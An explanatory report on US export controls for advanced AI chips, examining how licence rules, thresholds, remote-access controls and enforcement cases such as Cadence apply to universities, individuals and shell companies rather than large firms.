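# Enforcing AI chip and compute controls on universities, individuals and other non-corporate holders

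## What is controlled, who holds it, and why the kind of holder matters

Controls on AI chips are legal limits on who may buy, ship or use the processors used for advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has set the most far-reaching ones since October 2022, mainly to keep the chips out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

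Enforcement relies largely on companies. Chip designers, server builders and cloud firms keep records, check who their customers are and have a lot to lose if they break the law. Not every owner of AI chips is like this. Non-corporate holders are universities, public institutes, state bodies and private individuals that own or use these chips. Shell companies are hard to place in either group because they exist on paper, often with one person and no assets behind them.

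### The chips and the case for restricting them

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Training or running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip that does thousands of multiplications in parallel is far faster at this than an ordinary processor. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American firm Nvidia adapted them. In 2017 Nvidia added units that multiply two small grids and add a third, each doing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock.

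The hardware is expensive and comes from very few places. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

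The American case for restriction is military. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears China could use advanced chips to modernise its forces, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. The review also reports that American policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, until the National Security Advisor called in September 2022 for as large a lead as possible.

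AI depends on chips, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Large installations are also easy to detect, since they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Regulators can measure computing power, and they can act on a supply chain with only a few firms at its key steps.

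Most of this argument concerns chips in bulk. A government can find a data centre by its power supply, but it can't find a single server in a university basement or a spare bedroom that way. Chip production is concentrated, which helps regulators, but this is of little use once a chip has left the dealer. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such governance, partly to protect privacy, though they concede that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little computing power. Exempting small holders therefore means deciding which risks to accept, and it does nothing about a person who buys a few chips at a time and passes them on to someone who has many.

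### The vocabulary of export control

BIS regulates "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence under the EAR permits a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. Under the 2022 rule, officials had to start from a "presumption of denial" when reviewing licence applications for advanced chips bound for China. According to GAO, an applicant can still get a licence, but only with enough evidence to overcome that presumption in the particular case.

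If a dealer in California sells a server with eight H100s to a firm in Malaysia, sending it there is an export. If the Malaysian firm then ships it to Shenzhen, that is a re-export. If it instead hands the server to another company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. Each of these can require a US licence, even if no American takes part. A deemed export occurs when a laboratory in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, which the law treats as an export to that person's country though nothing is shipped. Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer or country to one that is not allowed to have it.

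The rules apply to Taiwanese-made chips through foreign direct product controls, which cover goods that foreign plants make with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS added new ones for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022.

Some restrictions depend on who receives the item. The Entity List names foreign persons, a legal term that covers both individuals and organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items, and BIS usually refuses it. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, joined at times by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Because the list identifies parties by name, it doesn't name a company newly set up under a different name.

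### Measuring a chip and a stock of chips

BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

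TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The formula multiplies by bit length because halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. A bare count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives about 15,800, the same as at 8 bits. The main threshold in the October 2023 rule was 4,800.

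Governments change which chips they control, and much of what a holder may lawfully receive therefore depends on the date. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips and found that policy changes proposed at the time could reduce it from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

TPP rates a single chip. To measure a whole stock of chips, researchers use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. In its *FAQ* on chip ownership, Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Summit, the US government supercomputer that led the field in 2019, had 27,648 older Nvidia chips, equal to about 3,500 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed. Peak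 speed is a rough guide to usefulness, because performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

### Who owns the computing power

Companies own most AI computing power, and their share has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems, identified from company announcements, public rankings and web searches. Companies held less than 40 per cent of the computing power in these systems in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The combined share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15, and systems with mixed ownership or heavy state funding made up the rest. Public-sector computing power still grew in absolute terms. Epoch AI, working from the same research, estimates that it grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for the private sector.

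The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments disclose their machines more readily than firms do, so the true public share is probably lower than 15 per cent. Small holders do not appear, because a system needed at least one per cent of the power of the world's leading machine to qualify. In March 2025 that machine was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, so a university cluster opening that month would have needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to be included.

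For its 2026 ownership data, Epoch AI estimated total chip volumes from sellers' revenue, then assigned the chips to owners using company disclosures and analysts' reports, as its *Methodology* describes. By this method, it found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and Chinese customers together had just over 5 per cent, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

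These data don't list universities or individuals separately either, but they do allow a rough upper limit on their share. If Google's 5 million is a quarter, the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The cloud firm CoreWeave had some 850,000 of them and xAI about 550,000, or 7 per cent between them. Together with the five giants and the Chinese customers, they held about 83 per cent. The remaining sixth or so was spread across dozens of smaller cloud firms, ordinary businesses, national laboratories, universities and individuals. Epoch AI thinks the smaller cloud firms may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. Governments champion "sovereign AI" projects, but companies mostly own them, so they do not change this breakdown much. The estimate is based on data-centre sales, so it excludes gaming cards, the hardware an individual is most likely to have.

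The non-corporate share is probably well under a tenth outside China. But even one per cent of the 2025 total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Colossus had in March of that year.

Outsiders do not have a complete map of where AI chips are. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's July 2026 count covered more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction. Together they came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, only about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power. The distribution by country is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs and production records indicate that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China.

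An organization can use AI chips without owning them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, but owned very few of them because cloud companies supply its computing power. A university can also rent computing power. This matters for enforcement because the cloud company has records of what it rents out but not of chips the university buys elsewhere.

### What makes a holder easy to police

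Four features of a holder largely determine how easily controls can be enforced against it. Records let an investigator reconstruct what happened. A holder with assets can be made to pay a fine. One with a future to protect, such as a supply contract or a reputation, stands to lose more than the fine. Staff who are not party to a scheme may notice and report it. The table describes typical cases, and a very rich private collector or a tiny college would look different.

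| Holder | Records | Assets a fine can reach | Future to protect | Staff who can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Billing and usage logs | Data centres, cash, revenue | Chip supply, customers, investors | Many |
| University | Purchase and grant files; patchier logs of use | Buildings, endowment or public funds | Grants, reputation, partnerships | Many, including students |
| Private person | Receipts, perhaps | Savings and the chips themselves | Career and liberty | None |
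| Shell company | Registration papers and invoices, both easy to falsify | Often none | None; the owner can start another | The owner, perhaps a hired director |

Cloud companies keep good records for reasons that have little to do with export law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that they already log chip types, hours of use and power draw for billing and fraud detection. These logs do not cover chips that customers run on their own premises, such as those in university clusters and private machines. GAO also found that companies in the chip trade were updating their compliance programmes and voluntarily reporting their own possible violations to the government.

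The four features fit together in a simple sum. Let p be the chance that the authorities detect and prove a violation, F the fine, A the assets they can seize and V the value of the future business that the violator would lose. The expected cost of breaking the rule is then

p × (the smaller of F and A, plus V).

Records and staff raise p. Assets decide how much of the fine anyone can collect.

In a hypothetical case, an illegal sale earns $1 million and the fine is $10 million. A cloud company that can pay the fine, and would also lose $500 million in future business, faces an expected loss of $5.1 million even if the chance of detection is only 1%. A shell company with $50,000 in the bank and no future business can lose at most $50,000, so the sale would be profitable even if detection were certain. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof, and a larger fine would not deter it.

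A shell company has a registration number, a director and a bank account, and it can sign a purchase order. A know-your-customer check, the seller's inquiry into who a buyer is and what it will do with the goods, may therefore find nothing wrong if it stops at the documents. But one person runs the shell, making the decisions and keeping whatever records exist, with no compliance officer to object and no colleague to report the scheme. In one respect, that person is harder to deter than a private person acting openly, who at least risks a career and liberty. The shell puts a different name on the paperwork, and its owner can abandon it after the shipment. The threat of prosecution deters the owner only if investigators can identify him or her and bring a case where he or she lives or travels.

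Enforcement against the other holders also depends on whether American law can reach them. A public institute in China may have thorough records, a large budget and hundreds of employees, but American investigators cannot subpoena the records and American courts will struggle to collect a fine. The main American tool against such a holder is to cut off its supply through the Entity List and the licence requirement, which puts the burden back on the companies that sell the chips.

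## What the rules require of firms, universities and individuals

American export law generally treats companies and other holders of AI chips alike. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to any "person", including individuals, firms, non-profit organisations and government agencies. A student who sends a graphics card to Shanghai is therefore an exporter under the EAR, just as Nvidia is when it ships chips abroad.

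The duties depend on the goods and where they go. Almost anyone in the United States may buy, own and run any number of AI chips without a licence. The EAR apply when a chip leaves the country and continue to apply abroad, so a university in Bangkok that resells an old server must check whether the new owner is allowed to have it. One of the EAR's general prohibitions also bars people from buying, storing or using an item they know was exported illegally.

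### Liability and penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the violator knew the rules or meant to break them. A federal appeals court accepted this reading of an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), and BIS reads the current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the same way. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A professor who ships a controlled server to a partner laboratory in Beijing, believing that research equipment is exempt, has committed a civil violation but probably not a crime.

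Each violation carries a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The civil maximum is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, but *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed the same amount in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

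The fixed sum matters most in small cases. Eight H100s at their release price of $34,000 each cost $272,000, so the civil maximum for exporting them illegally is twice that, $544,000. For a single gaming card worth $1,600, the maximum is the fixed sum of $374,474, more than 200 times the card's price. BIS seldom needs to go near the maximum, but relative to the value of the goods, the maximum is higher for someone who exports one card than for a dealer who exports a large shipment.

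BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges, which shuts that person out of trade in goods under the EAR. For up to two years, it may make payment of a civil penalty a condition of granting or keeping a licence. Both measures hurt a server manufacturer or research university that exports every month, but have little effect on someone who planned only one shipment.

Some duties arise only if a person has "knowledge" of a fact, such as what the buyer will do with the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. In practice, this definition burdens firms more than private sellers, because sales staff and compliance officers collect information that the firm may later be accused of ignoring. A private seller who never asks questions has fewer warning signs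 on record, but deliberately not asking is no defence.

The record-keeping rules also apply to everyone, and generally require parties to an export to keep their documents for five years. A private exporter who throws away receipts commits a further violation, but investigators still lack the evidence those receipts would have provided.

### Universities and controlled technology

The deemed export rule, which covers source code and other controlled technology, matters more to American universities than to most holders because universities teach and employ many foreign nationals. Under the rule, a person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

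Giving someone hardware inside the United States, or letting them use it, is not a deemed export. "Technology" in the EAR means information for developing, producing or using an item, and the definition of "use" combines operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS counts information as "use" technology only if it covers all six. A Chinese doctoral student who trains a model on a cluster of H100s in Ohio learns how to operate the machine and little else, so she needs no licence. Confidential design files for the same chips, however, are development technology, which the control list covers.

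Even the design files may not require a licence for her. When BIS created the licence requirement for advanced AI chips and their technology, it excluded deemed exports. Older entries on the control list, which restrict other semiconductor technology on national security grounds, have no such exclusion. The exclusion for AI chips was in Part 742 of the EAR, which BIS amended in November 2026, so a university needs to check the current wording before relying on the exclusion.

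Most academic work does not raise these questions because of the exclusion for fundamental research. Technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but the exclusion no longer applies if the sponsor can veto publication.

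The exclusion covers researchers' findings but not the equipment they use. A physics department can publish everything it learns with an H100, but it still needs a licence to send the chip to Shenzhen. The exclusion also does not cover confidential information from outside, so a chip designer's private manual stays controlled even in a laboratory that publishes all its own work.

When a university group designs its own AI chip, the design may be fundamental research, but the finished chip is a physical product. Under BIS's foundry rules, a manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips until it can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming that presumption for designers it has not approved or authorised, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm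 Morrison Foerster. How much harder the presumption becomes to overcome depends on where the designer is. A factory could therefore have to treat a foreign university's chip as controlled even if the design is openly published.

### Gaming cards, luggage and temporary trips

A card for playing video games can be a controlled AI chip. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip that its maker does not design or market for data centres escapes control only if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 330.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

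TPP = 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeds the export limit on total processing performance (TPP) by 10 per cent. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a version for China with about a tenth of the processing cores switched off and a TPP of about 4,700. The limit applies to each chip separately, so a private person can send five hundred RTX 4090Ds as freely as one, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the sender knows of a forbidden use. Three or four of these cards have the combined TPP of an H100.

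The RTX 4090 is still easier to export than an H100. BIS created a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without applying for a licence, for chips like this one that reach the 4,800 performance threshold but are not meant for data centres. According to *China Semiconductor Export Regulations*, published on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, BIS later split the exception in two. Notified Advanced Computing covers Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and requires the exporter to notify BIS. Advanced Computing Authorized covers other countries of concern and requires no notice.

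Compliance staff at a firm know how to file the notice. A student taking a desktop computer home to Beijing must file it too, but has probably never heard of the requirement.

After the 2023 rule, a traveller could not take advanced chips to restricted countries under the exceptions for personal baggage or temporary exports, such as equipment that a researcher takes to a conference and brings back within a year. Section 740.2 of the EAR overrides the individual exceptions and allows only a few of them for these chips and destinations. Those allowed after the 2023 rule included the exceptions for replacement parts, some government uses and certain software, and the two for chips outside data centres. BIS also amended this part of the EAR in November 2026, so a traveller would need to check the current list.

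Few travellers will be affected. Laptop graphics chips are generally slower than desktop cards of the same name and fall below the 4,800 performance threshold, and a traveller can take even an RTX 4090 to Germany or Japan without a licence. The rule mainly affects people who carry or post high-end desktop cards to restricted countries, including those who do it for money.

### The exemption for small orders

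For a short time American policy offered small buyers an explicit exemption. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to nearly every country and capped the total that most countries could receive. To keep ordinary purchases out of the queue, the rule let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. At 15,800 per chip,

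26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s,

or about $58 million worth at the 2022 price.

The White House named universities, medical institutions and research organisations as the main beneficiaries. It reasoned that their orders were small and clearly harmless, and that licensing officers should spend their time on large data centres instead. The limit was generous by academic standards. A buyer who used the full limit in one year would have come close to the roughly 2,000 H100s that a new system needed in March 2025 to be included in Pilz and colleagues' survey of leading AI supercomputers.

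Universities had no special status in the exemption. Eligibility depended on quantity, so a trading company with one employee could use it on the same terms as a medical school. The exemption also counted each buyer separately, so ten shell companies with one owner could have received 17,000 H100s a year between them unless a seller noticed the connection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) made the opposite complaint, objecting that the rule created a worldwide licensing regime for mainstream products, including consumer ones, whatever the size of the cluster. The small-order exemption partly addressed this objection, but sellers would still have had to track each customer's total orders to know who was covered.

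The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. For a university in India or Poland, this was better than the exemption, since it could then buy any quantity without a licence. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it. An interim final rule takes effect at once, while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster, the 2026 rule removed several of the diffusion rule's licence exceptions and its control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

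### Who needs a licence in late 2026

The diffusion rule, which BIS no longer enforces, caused confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any entity that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the entity operated. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity: exporters need a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's German subsidiary, even though they do not need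 one to send them to a German company.

The test fits companies better than other holders. Xiamen University, a public university in China, has a campus in Malaysia. The campus clearly has a Chinese parent, but whether a public university counts as a "parent company" is debatable. A shell company in Frankfurt owned by a private Chinese citizen is harder still to classify, because its owner is a person and has no headquarters. An official could argue that the company's real headquarters is wherever the owner runs it from, but a seller who read only the registration papers would take it for a German firm.

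In September 2025, BIS broadened the Entity List's ownership test to cover certain affiliates of listed organisations, but in November BIS (2025) suspended the change for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. Without an extension, a new company that a listed institute controls faces the same restrictions as the institute, even if the company itself is not listed. A seller therefore has to establish who owns the buyer and whether the rule is back in force.

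US policy has loosened for buyers inside China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, about 15,800 TPP, but more memory. JD Supra reports that President Trump had announced a month earlier that the sales would be allowed in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government.

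The conditions are written for a large seller and an organised buyer. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and China may receive no more than half the volume that American customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip first. The Chinese purchaser must have adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening (BIS, 2026).

Several of the safeguards concern remote access, since a Chinese buyer could rent its chips to someone who would never get a licence. The seller must check that the buyer has measures against unauthorised remote use. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users based in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A Chinese university could in principle meet these conditions,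 but a private person could hardly do so.

The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports to China, exports from other countries and transfers within China (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). A Chinese company that lawfully owns H200s and wants to pass its old ones to a university in the same city must apply for a licence, which BIS will probably refuse.

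The rules can treat state bodies better than companies when political relations are favourable. Since July 2026, a rule from BIS (2026) has given the government of the United Arab Emirates licence-free access to advanced chips. Companies there get the same access only if they are approved.

BIS tightened the rules for several other countries in November. It now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. The table shows how the rules apply to a single H100 sent from the United States, assuming that neither the recipient nor its owner is on the Entity List.

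| Recipient | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University or resident in Germany | No | No licence requirement for this destination |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Parent company in China |
| Public university in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 | Diversion risk |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | No, but the exporter must report | Exclusion for US companies |
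| Government of the United Arab Emirates | No | July 2026 rule |
| University in China | Yes, with case-by-case review | January 2026 policy |

The Malaysian university is the clearest loser from the end of the diffusion rule, which would have let it buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It now needs a licence to buy even one, although a neighbouring organisation with an American parent does not.

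It is also unclear whether the exclusion for American recipients covers some non-corporate holders. BIS's summary of the rule says it covers "companies" based in the United States, while Morrison Foerster refers to American consignees and end users. An American university's research centre in Singapore would qualify under Morrison Foerster's description but might not under BIS's. An American who moves there with an RTX 4090 has no headquarters, so it is unclear how a test based on headquarters would apply. The licence exceptions for gaming cards might cover that person, but BIS originally wrote them for other groups of countries, so whether they apply depends on the amended text.

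### Renting chips from a distance

For most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one abroad. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, provided that foreign users could run it without downloading it or receiving controlled technology.

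Members of Congress have tried to change this by statute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access, so that BIS could require a licence for renting out hardware remotely as well as for exporting it. The bill had apparently not become law by June, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar were still calling remote rental a loophole. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes their own bill, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The wider debate continued in September, when Senate Democrats pressed the president over his dealings with Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). It is uncertain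 whether the Senate has since acted on the Remote Access Security Act.

In its November rule, BIS instead used its existing power over the chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It said in its press release that the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

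"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Morrison Foerster explains that the total can span several sites if their operator links them to share work as a single system. Commercial recommender systems, which pick the products or posts that shops and social media show their users, are an exception.

The licensing duty continues after the original sale. If a data centre abroad buys its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 760 H100s' worth to a Chinese company, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A public research institute in Indonesia that buys a second-hand cluster and rents it out when idle therefore has the same duty as a cloud company, though it may have no staff who know this.

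Renters below the threshold are largely unaffected. A private person in China who rents eight H100s in Tokyo uses about 126,000 TPP, roughly one per cent of the limit. A university research group that rents a hundred uses about 13 per cent. Whether rentals by different customers count together towards the limit is less clear. BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, ten shell companies could each rent 700 H100s from one data centre and stay under it. If it applies to Chinese customers as a group, the second company's rental would put the data centre over it. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up rentals as points on which industry should comment.

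The same wording affects Chinese universities. A university is an entity but would not ordinarily be called a company. BIS probably means to include universities, since leaving them out would let a firm rent through an academic partner, but a data-centre operator would want BIS to confirm this in writing. A Chinese citizen renting in their own name seems to fall outside both terms. BIS partly covers this gap by requiring data centres and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in the countries concerned, which could lead a careful operator to the individual behind a shell company.

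The new control may not reach chips that stay inside the United States. It covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement begins with an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A dealer in California who delivers a server to a university in Ohio does none of these. On that reading, the university needs no licence under this rule to let a research partner in Shanghai log in, although its contracts with cloud companies may forbid it to share rented capacity. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed but not completely reversed its old position on cloud computing.

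Data centres that served such customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS made contestable claims in the rule about whether some past arrangements of this kind were lawful. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027.

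## How control works through firms that comply, and how much gets past them

For most sales of AI chips, BIS relies on the seller to decide before shipping whether the buyer is acceptable. The seller must judge from whatever the buyer and other firms in the supply chain are willing to reveal.

### One sale, from designer to user

Suppose a research company in Delhi orders four servers with eight H100s each, about $1.1 million worth of chips at the 2022 price. The sale needs no licence unless the company is on the Entity List or has its ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and Nvidia sells them to a server builder such as Supermicro or Dell. The builder sells the finished servers to a distributor in Mumbai. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Delhi, which delivers them to the research company.

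Each firm mainly checks the firm it sells to. Nvidia knows the server builder well because it sells to it all year. The server builder exports the machines, so it has to find out who will receive them, check the names against the Entity List and ask who owns the buyer. It gets most of the answers from the distributor, which gets them from the reseller. Only the reseller deals with the research company directly, and resellers are often the smallest firms in the chain and have the fewest compliance staff. If the reseller lies about its customer, three larger firms can pass on the false information in good faith.

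Under BIS's long-standing guidance on the EAR, a seller can generally accept a customer's statements without investigating them unless it comes across a "red flag", a circumstance suggesting that the goods are going to the wrong place or person. For example, the customer may have almost no business history, want equipment that has nothing to do with its line of work, name a freight forwarder as the final destination, or turn down routine installation. In further guidance for AI chips, published in May 2025, BIS told sellers to look closely at customers founded after October 2022 and at data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling.

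A seller who sees a red flag must ask about the end user and the destination. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the seller must drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. Suppose the company in Delhi is eight months old and wants delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse. A lease and an electricity contract for a server room would remove much of the doubt, but a signed promise not to re-export would not.

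The seller's responsibility has no fixed end point. A firm that has resolved every red flag before selling to a reseller has usually done what BIS expects, and if the reseller then sends the servers to Shenzhen, the reseller commits the re-export violation. But BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, so the original exporter still runs some risk. An exporter that later learns of the diversion is barred from repairing or servicing the machines. BIS has fined the engineering company Exyte $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to listed organisations, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that enforcement now extends beyond manufacturers and the exporters named on shipping documents.

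Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that firms have little reason to look further than they must, because only wilful violations are crimes. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, also reports that BIS had been reluctant to use its power to fine firms without proof that they knew of a violation. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge firms with "knowing" violations if they fail to look into red flags and the goods are then diverted.

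Firms look harder at big orders. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Four servers in Delhi probably wouldn't get that kind of attention, and neither would most purchases by a university department or a private person.

### The Cadence case

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its customers included the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because the university had used American parts in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed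 staff in California and China the same day that sales to NUDT would now need a licence.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university without a licence by listing the customer as the Central South CAD Center, which the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes as an alias for NUDT. Cadence employees installed hardware on the NUDT campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's website. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer by its alias in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 an employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without a reference to the Chinese military. Sales staff earned commission, so they had a reason to keep the account open and prevent the compliance department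 from finding out.

Cadence stopped selling to the alias in September 2020 because of the alias's link with NUDT. In October, Cadence agreed to transfer the alias's contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close ties to the university, and it supplied Phytium with software and designs until February 2021. Cadence put Phytium's account on hold in March after an internal review, and BIS added Phytium to the Entity List in April.

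In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalty to more than $95 million. Each agency gave Cadence credit for part of what it paid the other, which left a net total of more than $140 million. BIS's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) lists 56 illegal sales through the alias, worth $45.3 million, and two further violations for the transfers to Phytium. The net total was about three times the value of the goods. Prosecutors took 20 per cent off the maximum criminal fine for cooperation, but withheld full credit because Cadence had not volunteered some relevant messages or interviews with certain employees in China.

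None of this money came from the university, which American courts had no practical way to fine. They could fine Cadence, which also had the records a prosecutor needs. Much of the case rests on internal emails and a slide from a quarterly sales meeting, which a one-person trading company would not have produced. Still, compliance staff can act only on what colleagues let them see, and Cadence's sales to the alias did not end until more than five years after the listing, even though its export control officer had sent the right warning on the first day.

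### Penalties and self-disclosure

The largest BIS penalty of 2026, and its second largest ever, also concerned semiconductor technology and a listed Chinese buyer. Applied Materials, an American company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. TrendForce, a technology research firm, identifies the buyer as SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. In February Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

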